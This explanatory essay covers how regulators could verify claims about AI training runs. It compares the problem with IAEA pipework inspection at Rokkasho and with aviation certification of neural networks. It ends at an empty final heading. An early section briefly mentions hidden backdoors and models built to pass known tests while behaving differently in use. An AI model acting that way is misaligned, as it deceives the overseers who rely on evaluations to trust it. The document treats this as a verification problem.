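# Verifying AI training and components that can no longer be inspected

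## Why a finished AI system does not show how it was made

Verifying AI training means checking claims about how an AI system was built. The developer, which trains or operates the system, makes the claims (technical papers call it the "prover"). The verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor, an inspectorate or another state, checks them. Laws on advanced AI increasingly depend on such claims, above all on how much computing power went into a model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators still have to take the developer's word for this figure.

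Inspectors faced this problem before AI, because some things can be examined only while they are being made. For example, once the pipes in a nuclear reprocessing plant are sealed inside shielded cells, nobody can walk along them to see where they go. The same is true of a trained model, and a rough understanding of training helps explain why.

### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer gathers text, filters it and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then takes in a batch of this text and predicts the next token at each position. A program measures how far off the predictions were, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. This stage, called pre-training, consists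 almost entirely of repeating that loop with new batches.

The largest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 specialised chips (GPUs), on a schedule of 1.2 million updates. The software periodically saved a checkpoint, a copy of the state of the run, so that work could resume after a crash. In one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. Forty-seven of the stops were planned, some for maintenance and some so that operators could change the configuration or the dataset, so the training setup was still changing during the run.

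A checkpoint needs more than the weights to resume a training run properly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the other requirements as the running averages that the update rule keeps for each weight, the state of the random-number generator, and the current position in the schedule and in the data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can diverge from the original even though the weights look plausible.

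The developer then post-trains the model, updating its weights further on much smaller sets of examples and human preferences until the text predictor behaves like an assistant that follows instructions. Meta did several rounds of post-training and added its safety measures at the same stage.

Training leaves behind a file of numbers, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at about 810 gigabytes for a model of this size. The file contains no list of the training documents, no settings and no trace of abandoned attempts, and each update has overwritten the result of the one before. A developer could in principle keep a copy after every update, but 1.2 million copies would take up about 970 petabytes, roughly four times the capacity of the storage system Meta used for the run. Anyone who wants a fuller record therefore has to decide what to keep before the run starts.

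### Four obstacles to a later inspection

People say "black box" about several different problems, and the remedies have little in common.

One reason is that training has already ended, so nobody can go back and watch the data being fed in. Even a fully cooperative developer cannot help if it kept no records.

Secrecy is the only one of the four obstacles that permission would remove, because the evidence exists but its owner withholds it, usually for commercial or security reasons. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) sets out what outsiders get at each level of openness. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If the developer releases the weights, they also learn the architecture and can run the model themselves. They learn the training data, procedure and settings only if the developer discloses them, which few do.

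An auditor also cannot read a model's weights line by line like ordinary software, because no line in a weights file corresponds to "refuse this request". Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that this leaves room for hidden backdoors, and for models built to do well on known tests and behave differently in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a frontier model's inner workings to another party. Tests of the finished model can find a good deal, including deliberately planted objectives, but they cover only the inputs the testers thought to try.

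Finished hardware is also hard to inspect. A chip's circuits lie under layers of metal inside a closed package, and an examiner who wants to trace the wiring normally has to strip off those layers, which destroys the chip. The examiner must then assume that the chips still in service are the same as the one destroyed. This matters because several schemes for checking AI training rely on chips to report what they ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says rival states would have to audit the hardware jointly before they could be confident that it contains no secret backdoors.

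### Why not train it again?

If the developer hands over its data and code, the verifier could repeat the run and compare the results, but this would be expensive. Meta's model, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the speed Meta reports for its chips, a cluster of 16,384 of them would need about 67 days of uninterrupted running, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run of this class. For Grok 4, a later model from the company xAI, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million chip-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

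A verifier who could afford to retrain the model would still not get an answer. Chips round their numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,001. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and each update builds on the last, so small differences can grow. Aguirre and Millet stress that identical code and data can therefore yield different weights. The verifier learns nothing if the second model doesn't match the first, because an honest developer's run would very likely not have matched either.

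Re-running a short stretch of training is more promising than repeating all of it, because the re-run has less time to diverge from the original. Repeating a chosen stretch from a saved checkpoint is called replay, and it requires a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, the code, the random seeds and the checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer give the transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, and says that partial re-running there could verify practically every property of a run. This only works if somebody kept the transcript and can show that it is genuine.

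### What there is to check, and when

Most of the disputed claims are about the data, the computing power, the procedure, or the identity of the model that people end up using.

A developer may claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset, or that it left out certain data, such as copyrighted books or the questions from a test later used to evaluate the model. The second claim is harder to support because it requires a complete account of the training data.

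The total computing power used to train a model is a single number, but outsiders rely on the developer to calculate it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a model's technical report, gives the calculation. The developer multiplied an average of 65.5 trillion operations per second per chip by about 235,000 chip-hours, got 5.5 × 10²² operations for pre-training, and added the later stages to reach 5.7 × 10²². Nothing suggests that the figure is wrong, but the developer measured both factors and chose which stages to include.

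The training procedure includes details such as how much of the training used reinforcement learning (reward for successful outputs) and whether the agreed safety training took place. Observing a data center from outside does not reveal these details. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

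People tend to forget to ask whether the model that was audited is the one in use. An auditor may certify one model in good faith while the developer serves another to the public. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a partial fix: the developer signs its statements about data, code and settings together with a fingerprint of the exact model file. Anyone who downloads the file can then check that the statements belong to it, but people who use the model over the internet cannot, because they never have the file.

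A verifier can check any of these claims at three moments. The first is before the run begins or the hardware is sealed, when an inspector can examine the dataset, code or chips themselves. This gives the most direct evidence, but the inspector has to be there at the right time, and seals, cameras or logs must then provide assurance that nobody has changed what the inspector saw. Nuclear inspectors call that assurance continuity of knowledge. The second is during the work, for example when chips log their activity or the developer publishes fingerprints of each day's results. This makes it much harder to invent a false history later, but it makes the run slower and more expensive. The third is afterwards, when the verifier works from records. This is called deferred inspection, and it lets everyone wait to examine anything until there is a reason to or somebody has invented a better method,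 but it depends entirely on the records.

### Fixing a record before anyone examines it

A commitment stops a developer from rewriting its records later without being detected. The developer runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one, so a replaced file would not match the published fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents unless an outsider can guess them, hash the guess and compare. Xia and colleagues prevent this by mixing a long random number into each record before hashing.

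A Merkle tree lets a developer publish one fingerprint for a million records instead of one for each. Suppose there are four checkpoints, with fingerprints a, b, c and d. The developer hashes a and b together to get P, hashes c and d together to get Q, then hashes P and Q together to get the root, which it publishes. If a verifier later asks for the third checkpoint, the developer provides it along with d and P. The verifier hashes the checkpoint to get c, hashes c and d together to get Q, then hashes P and Q together and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the checkpoint was in the set when the root was published, and the verifier has confirmed this without seeing the other three.

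The saving grows with the size of the set, because each doubling adds only one fingerprint to the proof. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calculates that, for a model of 7 billion weights in 27 million blocks, 25 fingerprints (about 800 bytes) are enough to tie any one block to the root. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, also uses such trees to avoid keeping every checkpoint. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist hashes that pass's checkpoints into a tree and records the root on a ledger. The scheme then draws a few segments for checking, and the scientist keeps those and deletes the rest.

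A developer can commit to invented records and still produce valid hashes. Xia and colleagues state explicitly that a valid hash does not certify that the computation took place, so someone has to redo part of the work and compare the results. If the developer knew in advance which steps the verifier would pick, it could do those honestly and make up the others. The protocol from Xia and colleagues therefore requires the developer to commit to everything first. The steps are then selected using the first value that a public source of random numbers produces after the commitment.

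### How much a random sample catches

A spot check examines a random selection of records that the developer can no longer change. If a share f of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the developer has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection. With 460 checks, the chance falls below 1%. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives this figure for checks on companies that store other people's files. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten billion records as on ten thousand, which is why so many verification schemes include spot checks.

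If only one of a million records is false, the same 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to open 950,000 records, which is little less work than opening them all.

So how useful a spot check is depends on how much the developer would have to falsify. If a training run's records are otherwise complete, a developer that wants to hide half its computing power must falsify a large part of them, and a small sample will very probably expose it. A developer that adds a few extra documents to the training data has to falsify almost none of the records. Shavit assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. A 95% risk of exposure might well deter such a developer, but a 0.03% risk would not.

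Ateniese and colleagues protect stored files against rare damage by adding redundant data. The owner can rebuild a few lost blocks, and any damage too large to repair is large enough for a spot check to find. Training has no equivalent way to repair a small change. Xia and colleagues point out that if a developer tampers with a single update, every later step may still follow correctly from the altered weights. The record then contains only one false entry, but the effects of the tampering can persist into the finished model.

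The formula also applies only if the false record is among those being sampled. If a developer trains a second model on undeclared chips, the set contains no record of that training. Shavit proposes that inspectors randomly sample the chips themselves, which works only if someone has kept track of every chip since it left the factory.

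## The Rokkasho reprocessing plant: inspecting pipework before it is sealed in

Under its safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the 1980s Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho, in the north, to recover plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. In such a plant, machines cut up the fuel, acid dissolves it, and a chemical process separates the plutonium and uranium from the other, intensely radioactive contents. This happens inside cells, which are heavily shielded rooms full of tanks and pipes. People can hardly enter a cell once it holds radioactive solution, so inspectors had to check the pipe routes during construction.

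Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, call Rokkasho the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. The plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in the fuel) a year. Tokai, Japan's earlier plant, could handle about 100 tonnes, and a German plant at Karlsruhe about 30.

### What a hidden pipe could do

The IAEA's basic method is accounting, in which the operator measures what goes in, what comes out and what is still inside, and inspectors check whether the figures agree. This gets harder as plants get bigger. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, measurement uncertainty tends to stay at a fixed percentage of the quantity measured, for example 1–2% where inspectors take samples. Karlsruhe produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, and at the same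 ratio of plutonium to fuel Rokkasho would produce about 8 tonnes. An uncertainty of 1% would therefore be 3 kilograms at Karlsruhe and 80 kilograms at Rokkasho, which is ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. Balancing the accounts several times a year reduces the problem but does not remove it.

A hidden pipe would let an operator exploit this slack. Suppose the pipe branches off just before the input accountability tank, where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel. Until then, the only record of the fuel's plutonium content is the reactor operator's calculation. These calculations are often poor, and Ehinger and Johnson name them as a cause of mismatches with the plant's measurements. The plant would never measure the diverted solution, and the shortfall would look like another error in the reactor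 operator's calculation.

A branch after the tank would be riskier for the operator, because the plutonium would already be in the accounts and each theft would have to stay within the measurement error to go unnoticed. An extra pipe could also bring solution into the process. One of the IAEA's concerns is that a plant might process undeclared fuel, and solution from that fuel could enter unmeasured through an inlet that bypassed the input tank.

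Seals and cameras on a cell's doors do not help if material can leave through a pipe in the wall, so inspectors need to know about every relevant pipe before the cell is sealed.

### Tokai, where the inspectors came late

The IAEA already had experience of inspecting a reprocessing plant after it was built. In 1969 it inspected its first, West Valley in New York State, which was already running. The inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and made their own record of the readings. At the time, an operator had to notify the IAEA of a new plant only six months before it started up. By then the plant was built, so inspectors had to fit any equipment they wanted around what was already there.

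The Tokai plant opened in 1978. Nine years later the IAEA drew up a 28-item improvement plan, which took about ten years to carry out. The plan showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had had little or no say in its design. Safeguards had not been a priority for the people who built and ran the plant. Ehinger and Johnson describe the early attempts to retrofit them as either unusable or inadequate.

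One of the mundane reasons was that running data cables through a finished plant is nearly impossible. The inspectors also wanted equipment that could take trustworthy samples with no inspector present, but concluded that installing it at Tokai would be too intrusive and expensive. The IAEA kept one inspector at Tokai on each of three shifts whenever the plant ran.

Some retrofits were useful. As the technology became available, new instruments were installed to track the volume of solution in the main process tanks, and Ehinger and Johnson consider these of significant value despite their limitations. An instrument added later can monitor what flows through a tank from then on, but it provides much less information about how the tank was connected years before.

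### The LASCAR forum

There was some international doubt about whether the IAEA could cope with a plant eight times the size of Tokai. From 1988 to 1992, a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), paid for largely by the Japanese government, worked on the problem. More than 50 experts took part, from government, laboratories and industry in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA and the European Commission also sent representatives.

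The LASCAR forum accepted that measurements alone were not sensitive or reliable enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity in time, so the IAEA would need other evidence that the plant was operating as declared. It therefore recommended that the operator hand over design information early and that inspectors keep verifying it for as long as the plant existed. It wanted seals and cameras wherever possible, with two independent systems protecting any material that would be hard to measure again. It also recommended that the process be monitored continuously and that the inspectors and the operator share some instruments to save money and space.

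*Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that the forum had much more influence on the inspection plan than on the plant. Some of its recommendations also turned out to be more expensive and technically harder than its members had expected.

The six-month rule no longer applies. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must now submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility.

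### Checking the building as it went up

Design information verification means comparing the plant as built with the design the operator declared. Inspectors first check the design documents for gaps and contradictions, then visit the site repeatedly during construction. The IAEA's guide describes inspectors photographing the work, watching concrete pours for floors and walls, measuring rooms, tracing pipe runs and noting every place where a pipe passes through a containment wall. They also walk through the building with the detailed drawings, looking for anything the drawings leave out.

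The IAEA received preliminary designs for Rokkasho very early and could plan its visits around them. It still could not check everything, so inspectors ranked the plant's features by their importance to safeguards. They verified the most important features completely and checked the others less thoroughly as their importance decreased, with only a small random sample checked among the least important.

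The ranking matters because a spot check will probably miss a single extra pipe. Inspectors therefore had to look at everything in the places where one pipe would be enough. The weakness is that someone has to identify those places correctly, and an operator who knew the ranking would put the pipe where inspectors rarely looked. The IAEA generally chooses a different subset of checks for each visit, which makes that harder to plan.

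Secrecy complicated the work, because some design details are commercially valuable or would help another state build its own plant. Johnson and Ehinger advise keeping the amount of such material small and storing it at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that neither side can access the drawings without breaking the other's seal. Inspectors can also often verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by observing tests or examining the equipment around it.

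Somebody could also have altered a cell between its approval and its permanent closure, so the inspectors returned just before closure and rechecked a random selection of its features. They also traced and documented the critical pipe runs.

To get a more exact record, the IAEA's Rokkasho project office asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, to develop a laser scanner. The scanner measures the distance to the surfaces around it and builds a three-dimensional model of the room, which inspectors can use to measure the pipes. If they scan the room again later, software can compare the two models. In an example from the IAEA's guide, the software marks every change to a glove box (a sealed work enclosure) in red.

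This kind of scanner records only surfaces in its line of sight, so the guide suggests using endoscopes to look for branches in pipework that inspectors cannot reach, and ground-penetrating radar to find hidden structures.

### After the cells closed

Once inspectors had checked the construction and the cells were closed, the IAEA had to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means being able to tell whether anything has changed since inspectors last looked. It relies on seals at the entrances, cameras, and rules for anyone who needs to go back in. If engineers have to modify something after the first inspection, for example, an inspector can watch the work and then reseal the entrance.

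Johnson and Ehinger describe continuity of knowledge as the biggest challenge of the design verification at Rokkasho. In their earlier report, they concede that efforts to maintain it were "not always successful". This matters because a lapse is hard to repair. Inspectors could in theory re-verify some of the pipe runs, but only with great difficulty. When the two reports appeared, nobody had yet adapted the laser scanner for use in areas that had become contaminated, so the existing scans of those areas were a good baseline but could not be compared with new ones.

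The plant has about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems, which together produce hundreds of signals. Inspectors spend a lot of time reviewing the camera footage, even with software to help. Johnson and Ehinger think the IAEA used cameras in several places where a more sophisticated automatic system might have worked instead.

Most of the other systems track the nuclear material through the plant, from the storage of used fuel to the finished product. This gives inspectors some protection against things they missed during construction. If 500 litres leave one tank, about 500 litres should arrive in the next, and a large enough gap would suggest that some of the solution had gone elsewhere. A small leak could still be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

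Comparing many instruments also makes records harder to fake. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied events by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator and had no protection against tampering, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying several consistently would have taken great effort. At Rokkasho, the inspectors also track neptunium, another element in the used fuel. The operator declares how much should be in each stream, including the waste, and a difference from those figures may mean the chemistry is not running as declared.

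Shavit's plan to sample AI chips at random depends on a similar kind of continuity. Like a pipe, a chip is in one place at a time, and moving it leaves a gap. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without changing the original file or breaking the seal on the machine that stores it. Inspectors could use seals and logs to show that the copy they examined has not changed, but not to determine whether another copy exists.

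### Calibrating the tanks

The accounts also depend on knowing how much liquid is in each tank. Operators measure this indirectly, by bubbling air through a tube that dips into the liquid. The deeper the liquid, the more pressure the air needs. To convert pressure into volume, somebody first has to calibrate the tank by adding known amounts of liquid in steps and recording the pressure after each one. The result is an equation that the plant uses from then on.

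A false calibration could be as useful as a hidden pipe to an operator who wanted to divert plutonium. Suppose the input tank contains 1,000 litres but the calibration equation gives 990. The other 10 litres would not be recorded, so the operator could remove the plutonium in them and the accounts would still balance. Checking the pressure gauge afterwards would not reveal the error, because the gauge would be working correctly.

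The operator had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. The IAEA decided that slightly under 100 of them were relevant to safeguards and divided these into three tiers:

| Importance of the vessel | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| Lower | Took the operator's calibration data and derived its own equation |
| Higher | Witnessed at least one calibration pass and recorded the data independently |
| Highest | Fully inspected three calibration passes |

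In the lowest tier, the IAEA could catch a mistake in the operator's arithmetic, but it still trusted the operator's readings. The higher tiers removed most of the need for that trust but took a lot of inspectors' time. Johnson and Ehinger call the work "cumbersome, slow and resource demanding".

The calibration is also difficult to repeat. Staff often added the liquid directly to the tank, using calibration equipment set up inside cells that were later closed. Anyone checking a calibration now has to add liquid from outside, through pipes that may not be the ones used originally. If the new result differs from the old one, the cause may be a change in the tank or the new route. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that future plants install permanent calibration equipment and use it from the start, so that later checks happen under the same conditions.

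The input accountability tank got the most attention. Before installing it, the Japanese built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how it behaved and how well it could measure. A major design flaw still emerged during cold commissioning, when staff test a plant before any radioactive material goes in. The tank's air tubes had sheaths around them to hold them steady while the tank's contents were mixed. Air collected under the sheaths and produced false pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

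This is the clearest case at Rokkasho of verification finding a fault that mattered. The fault was innocent, but it would have distorted the measurement on which all later accounts depend. Tests on the installed tank revealed it after studying the drawings and testing a full-size copy had not. It could still be fixed because the tank was clean enough to work on.

### What went wrong

The IAEA had the drawings early enough to ask for changes while they were still cheap, but this helped less than it should have. The operator's contracts made the design very difficult to alter, and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed because it had not settled on its own inspection plan. Johnson and Ehinger think this is to be expected to some extent, and that the remedy is for all the parties to work on the inspection plan together from the beginning.

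The IAEA also began work "much too late", in Johnson and Ehinger's words, on the software it needed to gather signals from its instruments, compare them with the operator's declarations and flag discrepancies. The parties then had to change both the format of the declarations and the way the plant transmitted them. The operator and the Japanese authorities had similar trouble with their own systems. All three learned that designing such systems when a plant is almost complete is expensive and gives worse results.

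LASCAR's advice to share instruments also caused difficulties. An inspector who uses an operator's instrument needs to be sure that nobody has altered, removed or replaced its data. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho were installed with little or no such protection, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. An operator who sees the inspectors' measurements before making its own declaration can also adjust the declaration to match, so the IAEA's policy is normally to withhold its data until it has received the declaration. Having tried sharing, Johnson and Ehinger now prefer that inspectors own and control their instruments where possible, although they accept that a plant may not have room for duplicates.

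Inspectors want to pick tanks at random and at short notice, but the automatic sampling system has only a limited ability to sample several tanks at once, and its schedule needs a lot of advance planning. They could not take enough random samples at the monthly closing of the books, so they moved to smaller checks about every ten days.

Continuity of knowledge also depends on people. Five different senior officials led the IAEA's project between 1991 and 2006. Ehinger and Johnson warn that an organisation whose multinational staff changes continually will always find it hard to keep experienced staff and to keep track of what they have done. A successor may learn from a file that an inspector traced a pipe, but not why that pipe seemed important.

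The IAEA could not afford the project alone, so it shared the funding with the Japanese government and the plant's operator. Ehinger and Johnson say that the operator should bear the largest share of the burden in such projects. That arrangement suits a state that wants the world to trust its plant. Japan financed most of LASCAR, supplied its designs early and built test facilities, and the operator provided an expert to work with the IAEA's team in Vienna.

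The case is therefore weaker evidence about an operator with something to hide. The problems the two reports describe are engineering faults, late decisions and lapses in record-keeping. Neither report describes inspectors catching a concealed pipe, but one would expect that whether the operator was honest or had cheated successfully. Johnson and Ehinger are frank about what failed, but they were not outsiders, since both had published technical work on Rokkasho's safeguards before they wrote these assessments.

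### An unfinished plant

Rokkasho is still not complete. Its completion has been repeatedly postponed, and Japan's policy of reusing fuel lacks a clear path forward, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article from September reposted by nuclear-news.

Meanwhile, spent fuel is accumulating. Cooling pools at 17 Japanese nuclear power plants held more than 17,000 tons at the end of 2025, nearly 80% of their capacity, according to AP's *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). Rokkasho would need about twenty years to reprocess that much at its full design rate.

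The delay has also lengthened the period that the inspectors' records must cover. Some of the areas they had scanned were already contaminated by December 2009. For those areas, continuity of knowledge has had to last almost 17 years, and the plant is still unfinished.

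## Aviation: approving a neural network by checking how it was trained

Under clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for makers of medical devices, a manufacturer that cannot or does not verify the result of a process by inspecting it afterwards must validate the process itself. This means showing in advance that the process reliably produces what it should. US medical-device rules have incorporated the standard since February 2026.

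Sterilisation is the usual example. Opening a packet to look for bacteria ruins the product, so a manufacturer can only test a sample. A common target is that at most one item in a million carries a living microbe. By the formula for spot checks, the manufacturer would have to open about three million packets and find no living microbes to be 95% sure the target was met. Instead, engineers put strips carrying a million unusually hardy spores in the parts of the load that heat or gas reaches last, then run half the planned cycle. If no spores survive, half a cycle cuts their number about a millionfold. The full cycle repeats that reduction, leaving roughly a one-in-a-million chance that a spore survives. After that, staff only need to confirm that each load got the right time, temperature and gas concentration.

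Welding is similar, because the surest way to measure a weld's strength is to pull it apart. The manufacturer destroys some test welds, locks in the settings that produced good welds, and allows only qualified welders to use those settings. The clause also requires records, approval of any change to the process, and criteria for revalidating it.

Aviation regulators have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks, which include language models and most image-recognition systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

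### Why tracing the code does not work

Ordinary aircraft software has to be traceable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how developers must connect what the software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning if the aircraft descends below 200 feet with its wheels up. A line in the program compares the altitude with 200. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back, and someone has to explain the purpose of any line that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

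Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way, and changing a single weight may slightly alter the response to every input.

A standard check of whether software has been tested enough also fails for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain an undiscovered fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons (its basic units) to some degree. A single test can therefore score 100%, so the score doesn't show whether the testing was adequate.

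EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise, which means working on inputs it did not see in training, and be robust, which means continuing to work despite small disturbances.

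A sterilisation cycle runs thousands of times on slightly different loads, but a training run produces one model, which the developer can copy exactly. Engineers can test that model at length without destroying it, so learning assurance combines evidence about the training process with tests of the model.

### The W-shaped process

EASA worked out the details with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft. Their first study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. Such a system uses a camera to locate the runway, for instance by finding its four corners in the image. A second study followed in 2020 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the results of both.

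Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The studies added a second V for learning, making a W. Development goes down to training, up to verification of the trained model, down again to the version that will run on the aircraft, and up through the final tests.

The developer first defines the operating conditions. For landing guidance, these would include the types of runway, the weather, the light, and the distances and angles from which the camera will see the runway. Everyone can then judge the data and the tests against these written limits.

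The developer derives requirements for the data from that boundary. If the system must work at dusk on wet runways, the dataset needs enough images of wet runways at dusk. The requirements also cover label accuracy, since a network trained on images with incorrectly labeled runway corners will learn to put the corners in the wrong place.

In the next step, data management, the developer collects and labels the images and divides them into three sets: one for training, one for comparing candidate models during development (the validation set), and one for the final evaluation (the test set). EASA expects the developer to check that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and to document every step so that an auditor can trace any version of the model back to the images used to develop it.

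Before training, the developer also has to decide how it will measure success, which types of model it will try, how it will choose between them and what hardware and software it will use. It then trains candidate models, compares them and picks one. The evidence from this stage is the plan, the settings and the record of the choice.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires developers to get their training environment qualified if they want credit for it reliably producing safe models, but prefers them to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, frozen model. So even in a scheme built around the process, much of the assurance comes from the data before training and the tests after it.

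The developer then evaluates the chosen model on the test set to estimate how often it will be wrong in use. The developer also gives the failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system, because they need to know if, for example, the landing system mostly fails when the sun is low.

After the model passes this test, engineers must convert it to run on an aircraft, which has much less computing power than the computers used for training. They may have to store the weights less precisely or simplify the calculations. They must then show that the converted model is still accurate enough, runs fast enough and fits in the available memory. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to know how the conversion affects any guarantee obtained from the original model.

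Finally, someone independently checks that the data matched the requirements and that the developer used each dataset correctly throughout. In aviation software, "independent" normally means that a different person does the checking, possibly someone at the same company.

### What bound on error the tests support

The first study examined what can be guaranteed about a network's performance on new inputs. The simplest such guarantee comes from the test set. Suppose a landing system gives a wrong runway position in a share *p* of all the images it will meet in its operating conditions. Nobody knows *p*, but the developer can measure the error rate on *n* test images. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives 95% confidence that

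*p* ≤ (error rate on the test set) + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 images, the square root is 0.012. If the system gets 0.5% of the test images wrong, the developer can claim a true error rate of at most about 1.7%. If it gets none wrong, the spot-check formula gives a tighter limit of 0.03%.

These figures hold only if the developer chose the model without looking at the test set. Suppose the developer tried 100 models on the same 10,000 images and kept the one with the best score. Some models do well by luck, and the chosen one is likely to be among them. Allowing for this changes the 20 in the formula to 2,000 and widens the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. If engineers keep adjusting the model in response to its test results, this correction fails. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set.

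The regulator can't tell from the finished model how many others the developer tried, so it needs records of the process to judge how far to trust the test result. Publishing a commitment to the chosen model before opening the test set would stop the developer from later swapping in another model that happened to score better.

The test images must also be independent samples of the operating conditions. Ten thousand frames from 50 landings are closer to 50 observations than to 10,000, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. With an *n* of 50, the margin is 17 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a landing system. The data requirements matter for the same reason, since the bound does not apply to snow if the developer collected no images of it.

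An error rate per image is also different from an error rate per flight. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at 1.7% about 600 of them would give a wrong position. A real system would filter the results, for example by rejecting a runway that seems to jump sideways between frames. But glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so a run of five wrong frames is more likely than if errors were independent, when it would be extremely rare. The engineers have to measure how errors cluster before they can make strong claims about the filter.

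### From the studies to an approval

EASA and Daedalean's first study mostly left out the computers used to develop models and run them in flight. The second study covered these, using a system that spots other aircraft as its example, and returned to filtering and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues say the two studies together investigated every step of the W.

EASA and Daedalean's joint report is good evidence that a regulator and a developer can agree on what each step should produce. It is weaker evidence that the process works, because Daedalean co-wrote it and needed a process like this to sell its products. The report also includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future approval.

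The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did its own project with Daedalean, which resulted in the FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). Daedalean reports that the project included flight tests of its landing system and an assessment of whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA.

Daedalean then applied for approval of two versions of its traffic detection system, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters. Aviation regulators audit software in four stages, from the developer's plans to the final review, so they see some of the work while it is under way. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), delegations from EASA and the FAA had made several week-long visits to the company's offices and completed two of the four audits. The company expected its certificates by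 the end of 2025. In January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its press release, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but does not name an approval.

The FAA has meanwhile agreed to a method for approving a much simpler network. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics manufacturer, built a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the data and training procedure, and the test results, and the FAA accepted a way of showing compliance on that basis. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing procedures can handle a neural network, though Cofer works for Collins. The case was also easy because the pilot can ignore the advice and the older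 algorithm presumably gives testers a reference answer for any input, which a landing system does not have.

### The state of the rules

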